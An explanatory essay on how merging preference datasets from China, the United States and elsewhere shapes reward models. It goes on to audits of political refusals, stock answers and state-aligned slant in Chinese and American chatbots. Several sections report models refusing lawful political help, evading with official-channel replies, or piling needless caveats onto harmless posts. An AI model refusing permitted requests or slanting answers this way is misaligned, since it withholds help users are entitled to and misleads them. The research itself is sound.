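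If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 88% of the time, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 1.3. The Borda count guarantees a distortion of at most about 1.7. If people choose the better answer 99.995% of the time, those figures rise to 5 and 25. The worst case gets worse as choices become more reliable because someone with a slight preference then votes almost as consistently as someone with a strong one, so the votes reveal less about how strongly people feel.

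These limits ignore the KL penalty. With the penalty, standard training can do far worse, depending on which pairs of answers the developer compares. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an answer the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the two answers the chatbot could realistically give. A merged dataset full of answers from other companies' models could have the same weakness.

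An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in this setting, with or without the KL penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, rather than giving each answer a score. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it selects that answer.

That is better for average value in the worst case, but it doesn't settle whose norm should apply. If the sources supplied 52%, 38% and 10% of the records, a model trained by Nash learning without a KL penalty would always refuse, while the Borda count would rank the short account first. If they supplied 40%, 40% and 20%, the Nash-trained model would always give the short account, so its behaviour depends on how many records each source supplied.

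### The case for the simple method

A good defence of Bradley-Terry training is that much of the disagreement in preference data is error, which averaging removes. Slocum and colleagues concede that giving extra weight to the majority can help for this reason, and note that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF to random noise. If 60% of annotators correctly identify the better of two explanations, users are better off with a model that gives that explanation 98% of the time than with one that copies the annotators' mistakes.

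Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the method ranks answers by average value when hidden context affects all of them in the same random way. Even its tendency to discount strong feelings can be useful, since they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count's tendency to favor compromise may also suit a chatbot that serves many countries.

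The comparison with elections is also limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a new answer that satisfies more people than any of the answers being compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig for the point that a model has a vast number of possible outputs, which change as developers collect data. A theorem about three fixed answers may therefore overstate the conflict.

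These defences are strongest when a dataset's annotators share a guideline and sometimes misapply it, and much weaker when the merged sources follow different rules. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but annotators who follow the same rulebook all differ from another source in the same direction. Collecting more of their labels would reduce the random error but also give their rulebook more weight in the average.

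## Datasets that already mix countries

Public preference datasets reuse much of one another's data, so a developer who downloads one has often merged several countries' judgments without meaning to. Dataset builders usually report sizes, sources and benchmark scores, but seldom discuss whose idea of harm they are passing on.

### Inside BeaverTails

BeaverTails, the Peking University dataset, mixes countries within a single record. Ji and colleagues drew on more than 28,000 questions from a Chinese set of safety prompts and from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful responses. The answers were generated by Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had made by training a Meta model on text from an OpenAI model. The annotation company AIJet Data supplied the 70 annotators. The larger release has 333,963 safety annotations covering 99,734 different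 question-and-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness.

The researchers judged the labels against their own views. AIJet began with about 200 candidates and kept those whose test answers matched the research team's at least 90% of the time. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the data in each finished batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of that sample.

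Ji and colleagues rejected all the annotations from the first two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed most about whether a wrong answer is also harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit much of the improvement to changing the task so that annotators checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm before ranking anything, which helped them understand what the researchers intended.

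Disagreement among BeaverTails annotators therefore fell from 30–40% of labels to about 10% before anyone merged the dataset with another. Many of the early disagreements were surely mistakes or misunderstandings, but an annotator who held a different view on gun control also had to adopt the researchers' view or have the batch returned. Someone who later compares BeaverTails with an American dataset will find what looks like a single Chinese position, although the annotators started with several.

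The published agreement rate fits this reading. Two crowdworkers gave the same safety label 81.68% of the time. If each matched the researchers on 90% of labels and differed from them at random on the rest, the two would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The disagreement over safety labels therefore looks like random departures from the researchers' standard, although the average could hide real differences on particular topics. Crowdworkers agreed much less often, only 60.91% of the time, when ranking which of two answers was less harmful.

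Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the preferences in the data even though the annotators tried to apply "universal values". They planned to recruit more widely through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Wider recruitment would help less if the new annotators also had to agree with the researchers 90% of the time.

Some of the rules they had to match would surprise a developer elsewhere. The guideline lists encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and crime, although American law protects most such encouragement. It treats erotic short stories as unsafe, which conflicts with OpenAI's rules. It also lists eating dog meat as a controversial topic, on which a strong opinion is unsafe. But an answer that wrongly called 6 January 2021 the date of a Ukrainian election counts as safe, because the error has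 nothing to do with safety, law or morality. A developer who keeps only the words "safe" and "unsafe" imports all of these rules, along with thousands of labels about theft and drugs that hardly anyone would dispute.

### The successor changes the list

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 14 categories with 19. It dropped "Controversial Topics, Politics" and added "Endangering National Security" and "Disrupting Public Order". Terrorism, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation no longer have their own categories. A developer joining the two datasets by category name would therefore find few exact matches, even though both come from the same university.

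The two new headings are close to the wording of China's GB/T 45654, which lists endangering national security and undermining social stability. They could also cover espionage and riots, which every government punishes. A BeaverTails annotator could label the comment attacking the higher retirement age "unsafe" for being one-sided, but under the new headings the annotator would need to think it might cause unrest.

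The dataset also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. For these grades, the researchers drew on foreign sources, including American television and film ratings, the US emergency management agency, a European rating system for video games and Anthropic's policy on dangerous AI capabilities. Severe harm typically affects whole groups of people and needs national or international resources to repair.

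PKU-SafeRLHF has 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons. Twenty-eight annotators worked with AI on the labels. Language models wrote at least 77.6% of the prompts, including 14% from a model whose developer had removed its safety training.

Most of the labels are probably uncontroversial. When the researchers tested Meta's Llama Guard 2, its labels matched theirs on 88% of the answers. But a later Meta guard did far worse on Alibaba's Chinese political prompts, so the high overall match could still hide sharp disagreement over a small number of political answers.

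### How 5% of a mixture can supply its idea of harm

In March 2024, Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024), who worked in Illinois, at Salesforce and in Hong Kong, published RLHFlow, a recipe for training reward models on public data. They first combined six sources of ordinary chat. Because this mix lacked a safety component, they made two more versions, adding 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF to one and 150,000 to the other.

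| Source | Pairs | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 267,416 | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,547 | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 109,526 | Reddit users, through their votes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 30,000 | Peking University's annotators |
| HelpSteer | 21,576 | People rating answers for Nvidia |
| Capybara | 7,562 | GPT-4 |
| Orca | 6,405 | GPT-4 |

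The HH-RLHF portion appears to be only the helpfulness half, since its 115,547 pairs are close to Anthropic's total of roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons once duplicates are removed. That would also explain why Xiong and colleagues found no safety component in the mixture, even though HH-RLHF is known for its harmlessness labels.

PKU-SafeRLHF makes up 5.4% of this version but supplies nearly all the explicit judgments about harm. With it, a small model's score on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 0.45 to 0.80, while its chat and reasoning scores barely changed. Few of the other 528,000 pairs dealt with harm, so they did little to offset PKU-SafeRLHF's judgments. When sources conflict, the preference with the most records on that subject wins, so a small source can dominate a subject that the others rarely cover.

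Adding 150,000 pairs brought no further gain in safety, and the reasoning score fell to 0.70. According to the results table, that run also used a smaller chat mixture, so the extra safety data may not be the only cause. Xiong and colleagues considered adding even more safety data, but judged that 300,000 pairs would "dominate the whole training set". They discuss the balance between safety and general ability, but don't mention that the idea of safety came from annotators in China who had followed a particular university's rules. The benchmark mainly tests dangerous requests and needless refusals, so they had no reason to notice this from its results.

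The PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons in the recipe probably also followed older rules than the ones in the 2024 paper. That paper appeared three months after the recipe and describes 166,800 comparisons, too few to supply the 300,000 that Xiong and colleagues had considered. An earlier release may have followed a guideline closer to that of BeaverTails, under which strong political opinions were objectionable. The name "PKU-SafeRLHF" in a list of datasets doesn't show which guideline was used.

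A developer who judges data by benchmark scores has a reason to leave out the harmlessness labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 popular datasets and mixtures. The one trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness and red-teaming data came last, averaging 44.8 over seven benchmarks, more than ten points below the next worst. If developers switch to PKU-SafeRLHF for their safety data, they replace American crowdworkers' judgments of harm with those of a Chinese team, for reasons unrelated to either country's norms.

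Tulu 2.5, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, combines similar sources with a different result. It also draws on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, along with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Of these three, only HH-RLHF includes comparisons people made specifically for harm, so Anthropic's crowdworkers probably supply most of the explicit harm judgments. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Tulu 2.5 scored 76.7 on RewardBench, against 84.9 for an RLHFlow mixture with safety data and 79.2 for one without. Someone choosing by that score would pick the mixture with safety data and might never ask who labelled it.

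### Forty million pairs and fewer than 20 annotators

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, built SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 95% of the pairs are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese. The published breakdown covers tasks, languages and how controversial the pairs are, but not how many judgments about harm each source supplied, so an outsider can't work out whose judgments dominate.

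Some of the component datasets are themselves mixtures. Dong, one of the three people behind the RLHFlow recipe, helped compile one of them, Preference 700K, from eight sources. If Preference 700K kept the safety data from that recipe, prompts and labels have passed from Peking University to a team in the United States and Hong Kong, and then back to China to a company there, with each group adding its own selection rules.

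Liu and colleagues also curated the data they merged. They had language models describe fewer than a million of the pairs, rate how controversial each one was and write a short guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 annotators then checked some of the pairs. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, the annotators made roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgments, equal to less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset. Models labelled more pairs by following similar examples that people had judged. Reward models trained on these results then filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and language models handled the doubtful cases.

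The annotators had less freedom than Anthropic's crowdworkers because they had to apply the guideline for each pair instead of their own preference. Liu and colleagues admit that this may miss minority preferences. People also spent the least time on pairs where norms are most likely to conflict, because the team prioritized pairs that the models had rated objective and uncontroversial. The team also discarded pairs on which an annotator could not decide. The models rated 6.2% of pairs highly controversial, or about 2.5 million pairs if that rate holds for the whole collection.

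Suppose one of the sources follows a rule like BeaverTails' and labels the neutral summary as better than the comment attacking the pension reform. Skywork's reward model gives the summary a 30% chance of being the better response, so the pair goes to a panel of language models. The panel picks the comment because the user asked for it, and the pair joins the 14 million that the team discarded. The procedure treats the source's label as an error even though it correctly follows the source's guideline.

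In one experimental version, Liu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added the reversed pairs to the training data. The average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong, or at least out of line with the benchmarks. But the team did not check the reversed pairs rigorously and warns that some may reflect judgments that are not widely shared.

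Liu and colleagues avoided conflicting preferences partly for a practical reason. In early experiments, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial cues such as text formatting. They consider this finding preliminary. If it holds up, a developer who simply merges Chinese and American labels may get a reward model that scores answers on features such as formatting rather than on either side's idea of harm.

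### What a model's label brings with it

GPT-4 judged 281,383 of the pairs in the smaller RLHFlow safety mixture, just over half. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built UltraFeedback, and the Spanish company Argilla prepared the versions of Capybara and Orca that Xiong and colleagues used. These datasets have Chinese and European makers, but their judgments come from a model built by OpenAI, an American company.

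A person's label can at least be compared with the instructions that person received. GPT-4 also received instructions, but its scores depended on its training too, which was shaped by OpenAI's policies at the time and the people OpenAI had hired to apply them. The record doesn't include those influences. If those people had preferred cautious answers about religion, GPT-4 might score a careful answer about a prophet above a frank one, even when instructed to judge only helpfulness. A model trained on those scores would then learn the caution as if it were part of being helpful. A search for safety labels would not find it, because the record has none.

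Skywork combined the judgments of several models to reduce the bias of any one of them, but this does not remove the problem. The early panel had five American models (one from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Meta) and four Chinese ones (three from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek). If each had one vote and they split by country over an accurate account of the Tiananmen killings, the panel would favor the account by five to four. Without the two Meta models, it would reject the account by four to three. Liu and colleagues sensibly changed the panel during the project to get more capable models, but such a change could also unintentionally reverse a political judgment.

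Models are less reliable substitutes for people on subjective questions. Without human examples, Skywork's models matched the team's human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs but only 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples to follow, they matched on 84% of subjective pairs. The models can evidently learn a team's preferences from examples, so the few people who choose those examples influence millions of labels.

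Models affect the norms in a dataset even when people judge the answers, because models usually write them. If every answer about Tiananmen in a dataset is evasive, annotators cannot show that they would have preferred a frank one.

### Seven datasets that want different things

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find what a preference dataset rewards without deciding beforehand what to look for. They turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network (a sparse autoencoder) learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair. A language model uses examples of each feature to write a plain description of it, such as "refuses user's request". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature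 changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

They applied the method to HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Reddit votes, the Tulu 3 mixture, and two datasets designed to capture diverse values, PRISM and Community Alignment. The table shows some of the features relevant to harm.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
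|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
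| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |

The preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF agree, although annotators in China labelled the first and mostly American crowdworkers labelled the second. The sharpest conflict is between these two datasets and LMArena. Nationality may matter less here than what people were doing when they judged. Anthropic instructed the HH-RLHF workers to look for harm, while LMArena's visitors typed their own requests and voted for the chatbot that fulfilled them.

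PRISM's raters, who lived in many countries, disliked answers on controversial subjects that dodged the question, but also those that took a firm side. Their dislike of firm positions fits the BeaverTails guideline, and many American companies would approve of it too.

Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena datasets, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a merged dataset could therefore score the joke about a prophet higher or lower because it is a joke, regardless of its religious content. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

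The method has limits that matter for comparing countries. Movva and colleagues removed all prompts that were not in English, so the method would miss a conflict that appears only in Chinese or German. With 32 features per dataset, a rare subject such as Taiwan may not get its own feature. The features achieve 93% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting LMArena votes, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. They also don't show why people chose an answer. Community Alignment's annotators strongly rejected answers that mentioned environmental sustainability, mostly because the subject was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on those choices could easily learn to score environmental advice lower everywhere, even when it is relevant.

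Community Alignment records where its annotators live. Their country affected how they responded to answers recommending traditional, cautious choices that respect authority, and to answers that stressed sustainability. A developer who uses the dataset without separating it by country averages these differences away.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues also tried to repair LMArena. They found the pairs in which one chatbot most clearly refused a request and the other produced what they considered unsafe content, and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a harder test on which guessing would score 25%. A model trained on the edited votes scored 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the researchers report as 37%. Scores in other categories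 did not change significantly.

A thousand records were enough to change the model's idea of harm because they expressed that idea most strongly. The same votes also determine LMArena's chatbot rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This merge is more open than most. The researchers noticed a conflict, chose a side, published their reason and showed examples. Their choice is easy to defend for some requests, such as a story about a woman's sexual relationship with her dog, but less clear for others. One user wanted a comic interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it, and the other declined because the scene implied harmful acts. The voter preferred the interview.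 The researchers present this as an unsafe answer beating a proper refusal, but many American and European readers would call the refusal overcautious, and nothing in American law forbids the joke. RewardBench 2's safety score can't show who is right, because it measures agreement with the people who wrote the test.

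## How models trained on mixed sources behave

Movva and colleagues measured how their edited votes changed a reward model, which scores answers but doesn't write them. To learn how merging datasets changes what users read, researchers have to train the chatbot. Few have done this while controlling whose preferences they used. Most of the evidence comes from audits of finished models, which differ in many ways besides their preference data.

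### Changing whose preferences count

The best controlled experiment borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by lottery but make sure the group resembles the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this method to the multinational PRISM dataset. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and drew a panel of 145 raters. They then used DPO to train copies of the same Meta Llama model on four versions of the data.

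| Version | Raters | Pairs of answers | Rank in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's own sample of Americans | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of being on a panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |

The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers five times in random order. With the largest Llama model, which has eight billion parameters, the panel version beat the unweighted version in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted version beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%. The weighted version's lead over the unweighted one was twice as large with this model as with one an eighth of its size.

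Changing whose preferences count changes a chatbot's answers. All the copies started from the same weights, and the judge received their answers unfiltered, so the differences must come from the preference data and how training used it.

Whether the panel won because it was representative is unclear. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representation were the whole explanation, a typical panel should do about as well as the weighting, but this one did much better. The main experiment used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Training also went through the panel's pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. This extra repetition is probably not the main reason the panel won, because the ranking stayed the same when training was shortened to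 make the models change by similar amounts.

Although the panel sounds American, only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. It still beat PRISM's own American sample in 57.6% of comparisons. Quotas for age or religion don't capture jurisdiction, because a retired Protestant in Leeds can fill the same quota as one in Ohio. A developer who wanted labels that reflect American law or American views of political speech would need to add country to the quotas.

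### The missing experiment

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha and colleagues at Cohere's research lab compared training one model on several languages at once with training a separate model on each language and combining the weights. With the same data, the second method produced 7% less harm, so languages can evidently interfere with one another during training. But the experiment did not use different countries' rules for different languages, so it can't show what happens when those rules conflict.

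A direct test would start with one base model and one set of prompts and answers. Annotators in China, the United States and Europe would label the same answers under their own rules. Researchers would train one copy of the model on each set of labels and a fourth on all of them, then ask all four about pensions, prophets and Tiananmen. No one appears to have published such a test. Size would not be a serious obstacle, since Sana and colleagues found measurable differences with fewer than 60,000 pairs. Getting European labels would be harder, because hardly any exist.

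Without that test, researchers have to infer the causes of a model's behavior from the finished model. Suppose a Chinese chatbot will not describe the Tiananmen killings. Its pretraining text may have contained mostly the official account. Annotators may have preferred refusals in the preference data. The developer may have deliberately fine-tuned the model to copy official answers it had written. Or a filter outside the model may have blocked the answer.

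A tester can rule out the company's filter by downloading the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and running them on another computer. Telling the effects of preference data from those of deliberate fine-tuning is much harder, because both change the weights, often in the same direction, and companies seldom publish either kind of data.

### Political questions in Chinese and American models

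In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

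When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers could score. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

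The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about regulations and top leaders, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM refused least, and the version tested was released before China's 2023 Interim Measures took effect. This fits the idea that regulation changed the other models, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

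Any of the four causes may have contributed to these results. Pretraining is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because changing the question's language affected a model's refusal rate much less than switching from an American model to a Chinese one. The researchers mostly used the companies' own APIs, so filters may have produced some of the refusals. They also counted refusals by searching for short responses with words such as "sorry", which would miss long, polite evasions.

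In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. They wrote 216 requests, in matching versions set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Some of the activities supported the government and others opposed it, and some involved expressing an opinion while others involved organising people.

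| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it directed the user to official channels instead.

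The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests for criticism that involved no organising. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The comment attacking the higher retirement age is criticism of this kind. Its chance of refusal in China is probably well above 41.7%, since that figure averages over all three settings.

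When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly identified 95.2% of the critical opinions as not organising anyone, so an inability to tell criticism from organising doesn't explain the refusals. A broad labelling rule, such as one against "undermining social stability", could produce this pattern through preference data or written refusals. A filter could too, because the researchers counted blocked requests as refusals.

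The American models' refusals suggest that these models are not a neutral baseline. They refused more than a fifth of the requests set in China but almost none of the same requests set in other countries. American companies had no obvious legal reason for this difference. Their training may have taught the models that organisers in China risk arrest, or the models may have picked up the association from ordinary text. Either way, a developer who collected these models' answers as "American" data would import another set of refusals about China.

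Overall refusal rates can also mislead. Liu and colleagues separately compared harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. The Chinese models' extra reluctance compared with the American ones was 18.4 percentage points greater for political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

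### Separating caution from censorship

A model might decline to write about the Tiananmen killings because it avoids politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to check. Its main test asks models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. It also includes 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Each claim appears in four differently worded requests, all in English.

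The table shows how often some of the 19 models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 70% | 55% | 15 |
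| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% | −14 |

Ten of the nineteen models dropped by less than 10 points. Claude Haiku was generally cautious, often weakening even harmless posts with advice about journalism. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost every harmless post but very few of the critical ones.

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of an external filter. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. Kimi complied with about 48 of the 200, or 24%, compared with 88% of requests for harmless facts. If the filter had let the 55 through and Kimi had complied with them at that 88% rate, its total would have risen to about 96, or 48%. The visible filter therefore explains perhaps 24 points of the 64-point gap, and something else explains the other 40.

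Quelle and colleagues could not tell whether the DeepSeek models' behavior came from training or filtering, because a filter may return a message that looks like the model's own refusal. Pretraining alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in English, where critical accounts of these events are easy to find.

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote 92% of the critical posts, so a developer can't assume that every Chinese model has learned the state's idea of harm, at least in English. The result doesn't show how GLM behaves in Chinese or in Z.ai's own chatbot.

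These scores can also affect what a later developer considers safe. Kimi K3 promoted 25.3% of the state-media claims in the main test, the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic. Some of that apparent safety comes from avoiding the topic of China altogether. A team that chose Kimi as an annotator for its score might get labels that treat true criticism of China as propaganda.

### Censorship in the weights

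In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted in the downloaded version. When DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, many users assumed that the censorship came from the company's website and that downloading the model would remove it.

"R1dacted" examines censorship in DeepSeek's R1 using about 10,030 questions that the model either refused or met with a stock answer favourable to China. The questions came from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and covered 96 sensitive topics based on 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. The dataset excludes any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. Because of this selection, it can show what R1's censorship looks like but not how often users would encounter it.

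Only 2.7% of the responses were refusals, and the rest were stock answers. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 generated a claim that Taiwan had always been part of China and a hopeful statement about reunification. Both kinds of response lacked the reasoning that R1 normally generates before an answer.

The model most likely stops reasoning about particular subjects because its developers deliberately fine-tuned it on prepared answers, although preference training may have reinforced them. China's testing rules, which already limited refusals in their 2024 version, give developers a reason to prepare such answers. An external filter can't explain the behavior, because the researchers ran the model themselves. Pretraining can't easily explain it either, since ordinary web pages would not teach a model to stop reasoning about these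 subjects.

The checking step mattered because refusals of harmful requests can be mistaken for censorship of sensitive subjects. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, because many of them asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows how several causes can affect one product's answers. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report for the China Media Project with Swedish government funding, Colville, Yang and colleagues compared the downloadable version with Moonshot's international website. The downloadable version followed official Chinese positions on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, using sources it found online, such as Human Rights Watch. On other questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang, it began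 to use international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

The report attributes the more balanced answers to web search, and the interruptions are consistent with a filter that Moonshot had registered with the Chinese authorities. The model's training therefore pushed its answers towards the official account, web search countered this, and the filter cut off some of the resulting answers. Someone who tested only the website would misjudge how the downloaded model behaves.

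### The same question in Chinese and English

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese responses, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

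CAISI (2025) used a larger set of questions and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The two tests used different questions, so the scores don't show that Kimi was more slanted than DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI counted only Chinese narratives because it evaluates what the American government calls "adversary AI". A model could score zero on this test and still repeat misleading American claims. The newest Chinese models have no comparable score. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost (CAISI, 2026), and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute covered only cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

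Models can be more slanted in Chinese but refuse less. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests set in China and abroad was about 20 points, down from 62 in English. But 23% of the Chinese answers, compared with 2% of the English ones, avoided the request without refusing, for instance by recommending official channels. Counting these evasions widened the gap in Chinese, though it was still smaller than in English. The effect of organising people was similar in both languages, at 29 points in Chinese and 27 in English.

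The evasions resemble the "positive, guiding" responses that annotators are asked to write under China's labelling standard, so training examples in Chinese may explain them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in Chinese models that interpret images. It also finds that the prompt's language and the model's origin have independent effects. Chinese training data could account for the effect of language, and the developer's choices for the effect of origin.

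Pretraining probably explains why American models have some of this slant too. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that traced Chinese state media into CulturaX, an open collection of training text, and identified more than three million documents there in Chinese. The study found that models rate a government more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. An American developer could therefore exclude all Chinese preference data and still pass on some of the Chinese state's view of events.

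The same thing may happen with other governments. The fact-checking site StopFake describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but repeated Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers. The simplest explanation is Russian text in the pretraining data. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha in a separate Estonian test, DeepSeek added that China supports peace and dialogue, which looks more like an answer the developer wanted.

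### What passes to models built on Chinese ones

A company can build on a Chinese model by downloading its weights and training them further. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had done this, and found official Chinese guidance in models from all ten. The Japanese company Abeja, for example, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model listed allegations of human rights abuses in Xinjiang but added Chinese government denials. It acknowledged Japanese control of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only that Japanese name, but said they had been Chinese territory since ancient times when the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

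The team asked each question three times and did not calculate how often the slant appeared. This qualitative evidence therefore shows that further training can leave official answers in place, but not how much of the slant it usually removes. Attempts to "uncensor" Chinese models can fail in the same way. According to Colville and colleagues, these models may stop refusing yet still give the official account, because the developers who modify them look for refusals and do not notice one-sided answers.

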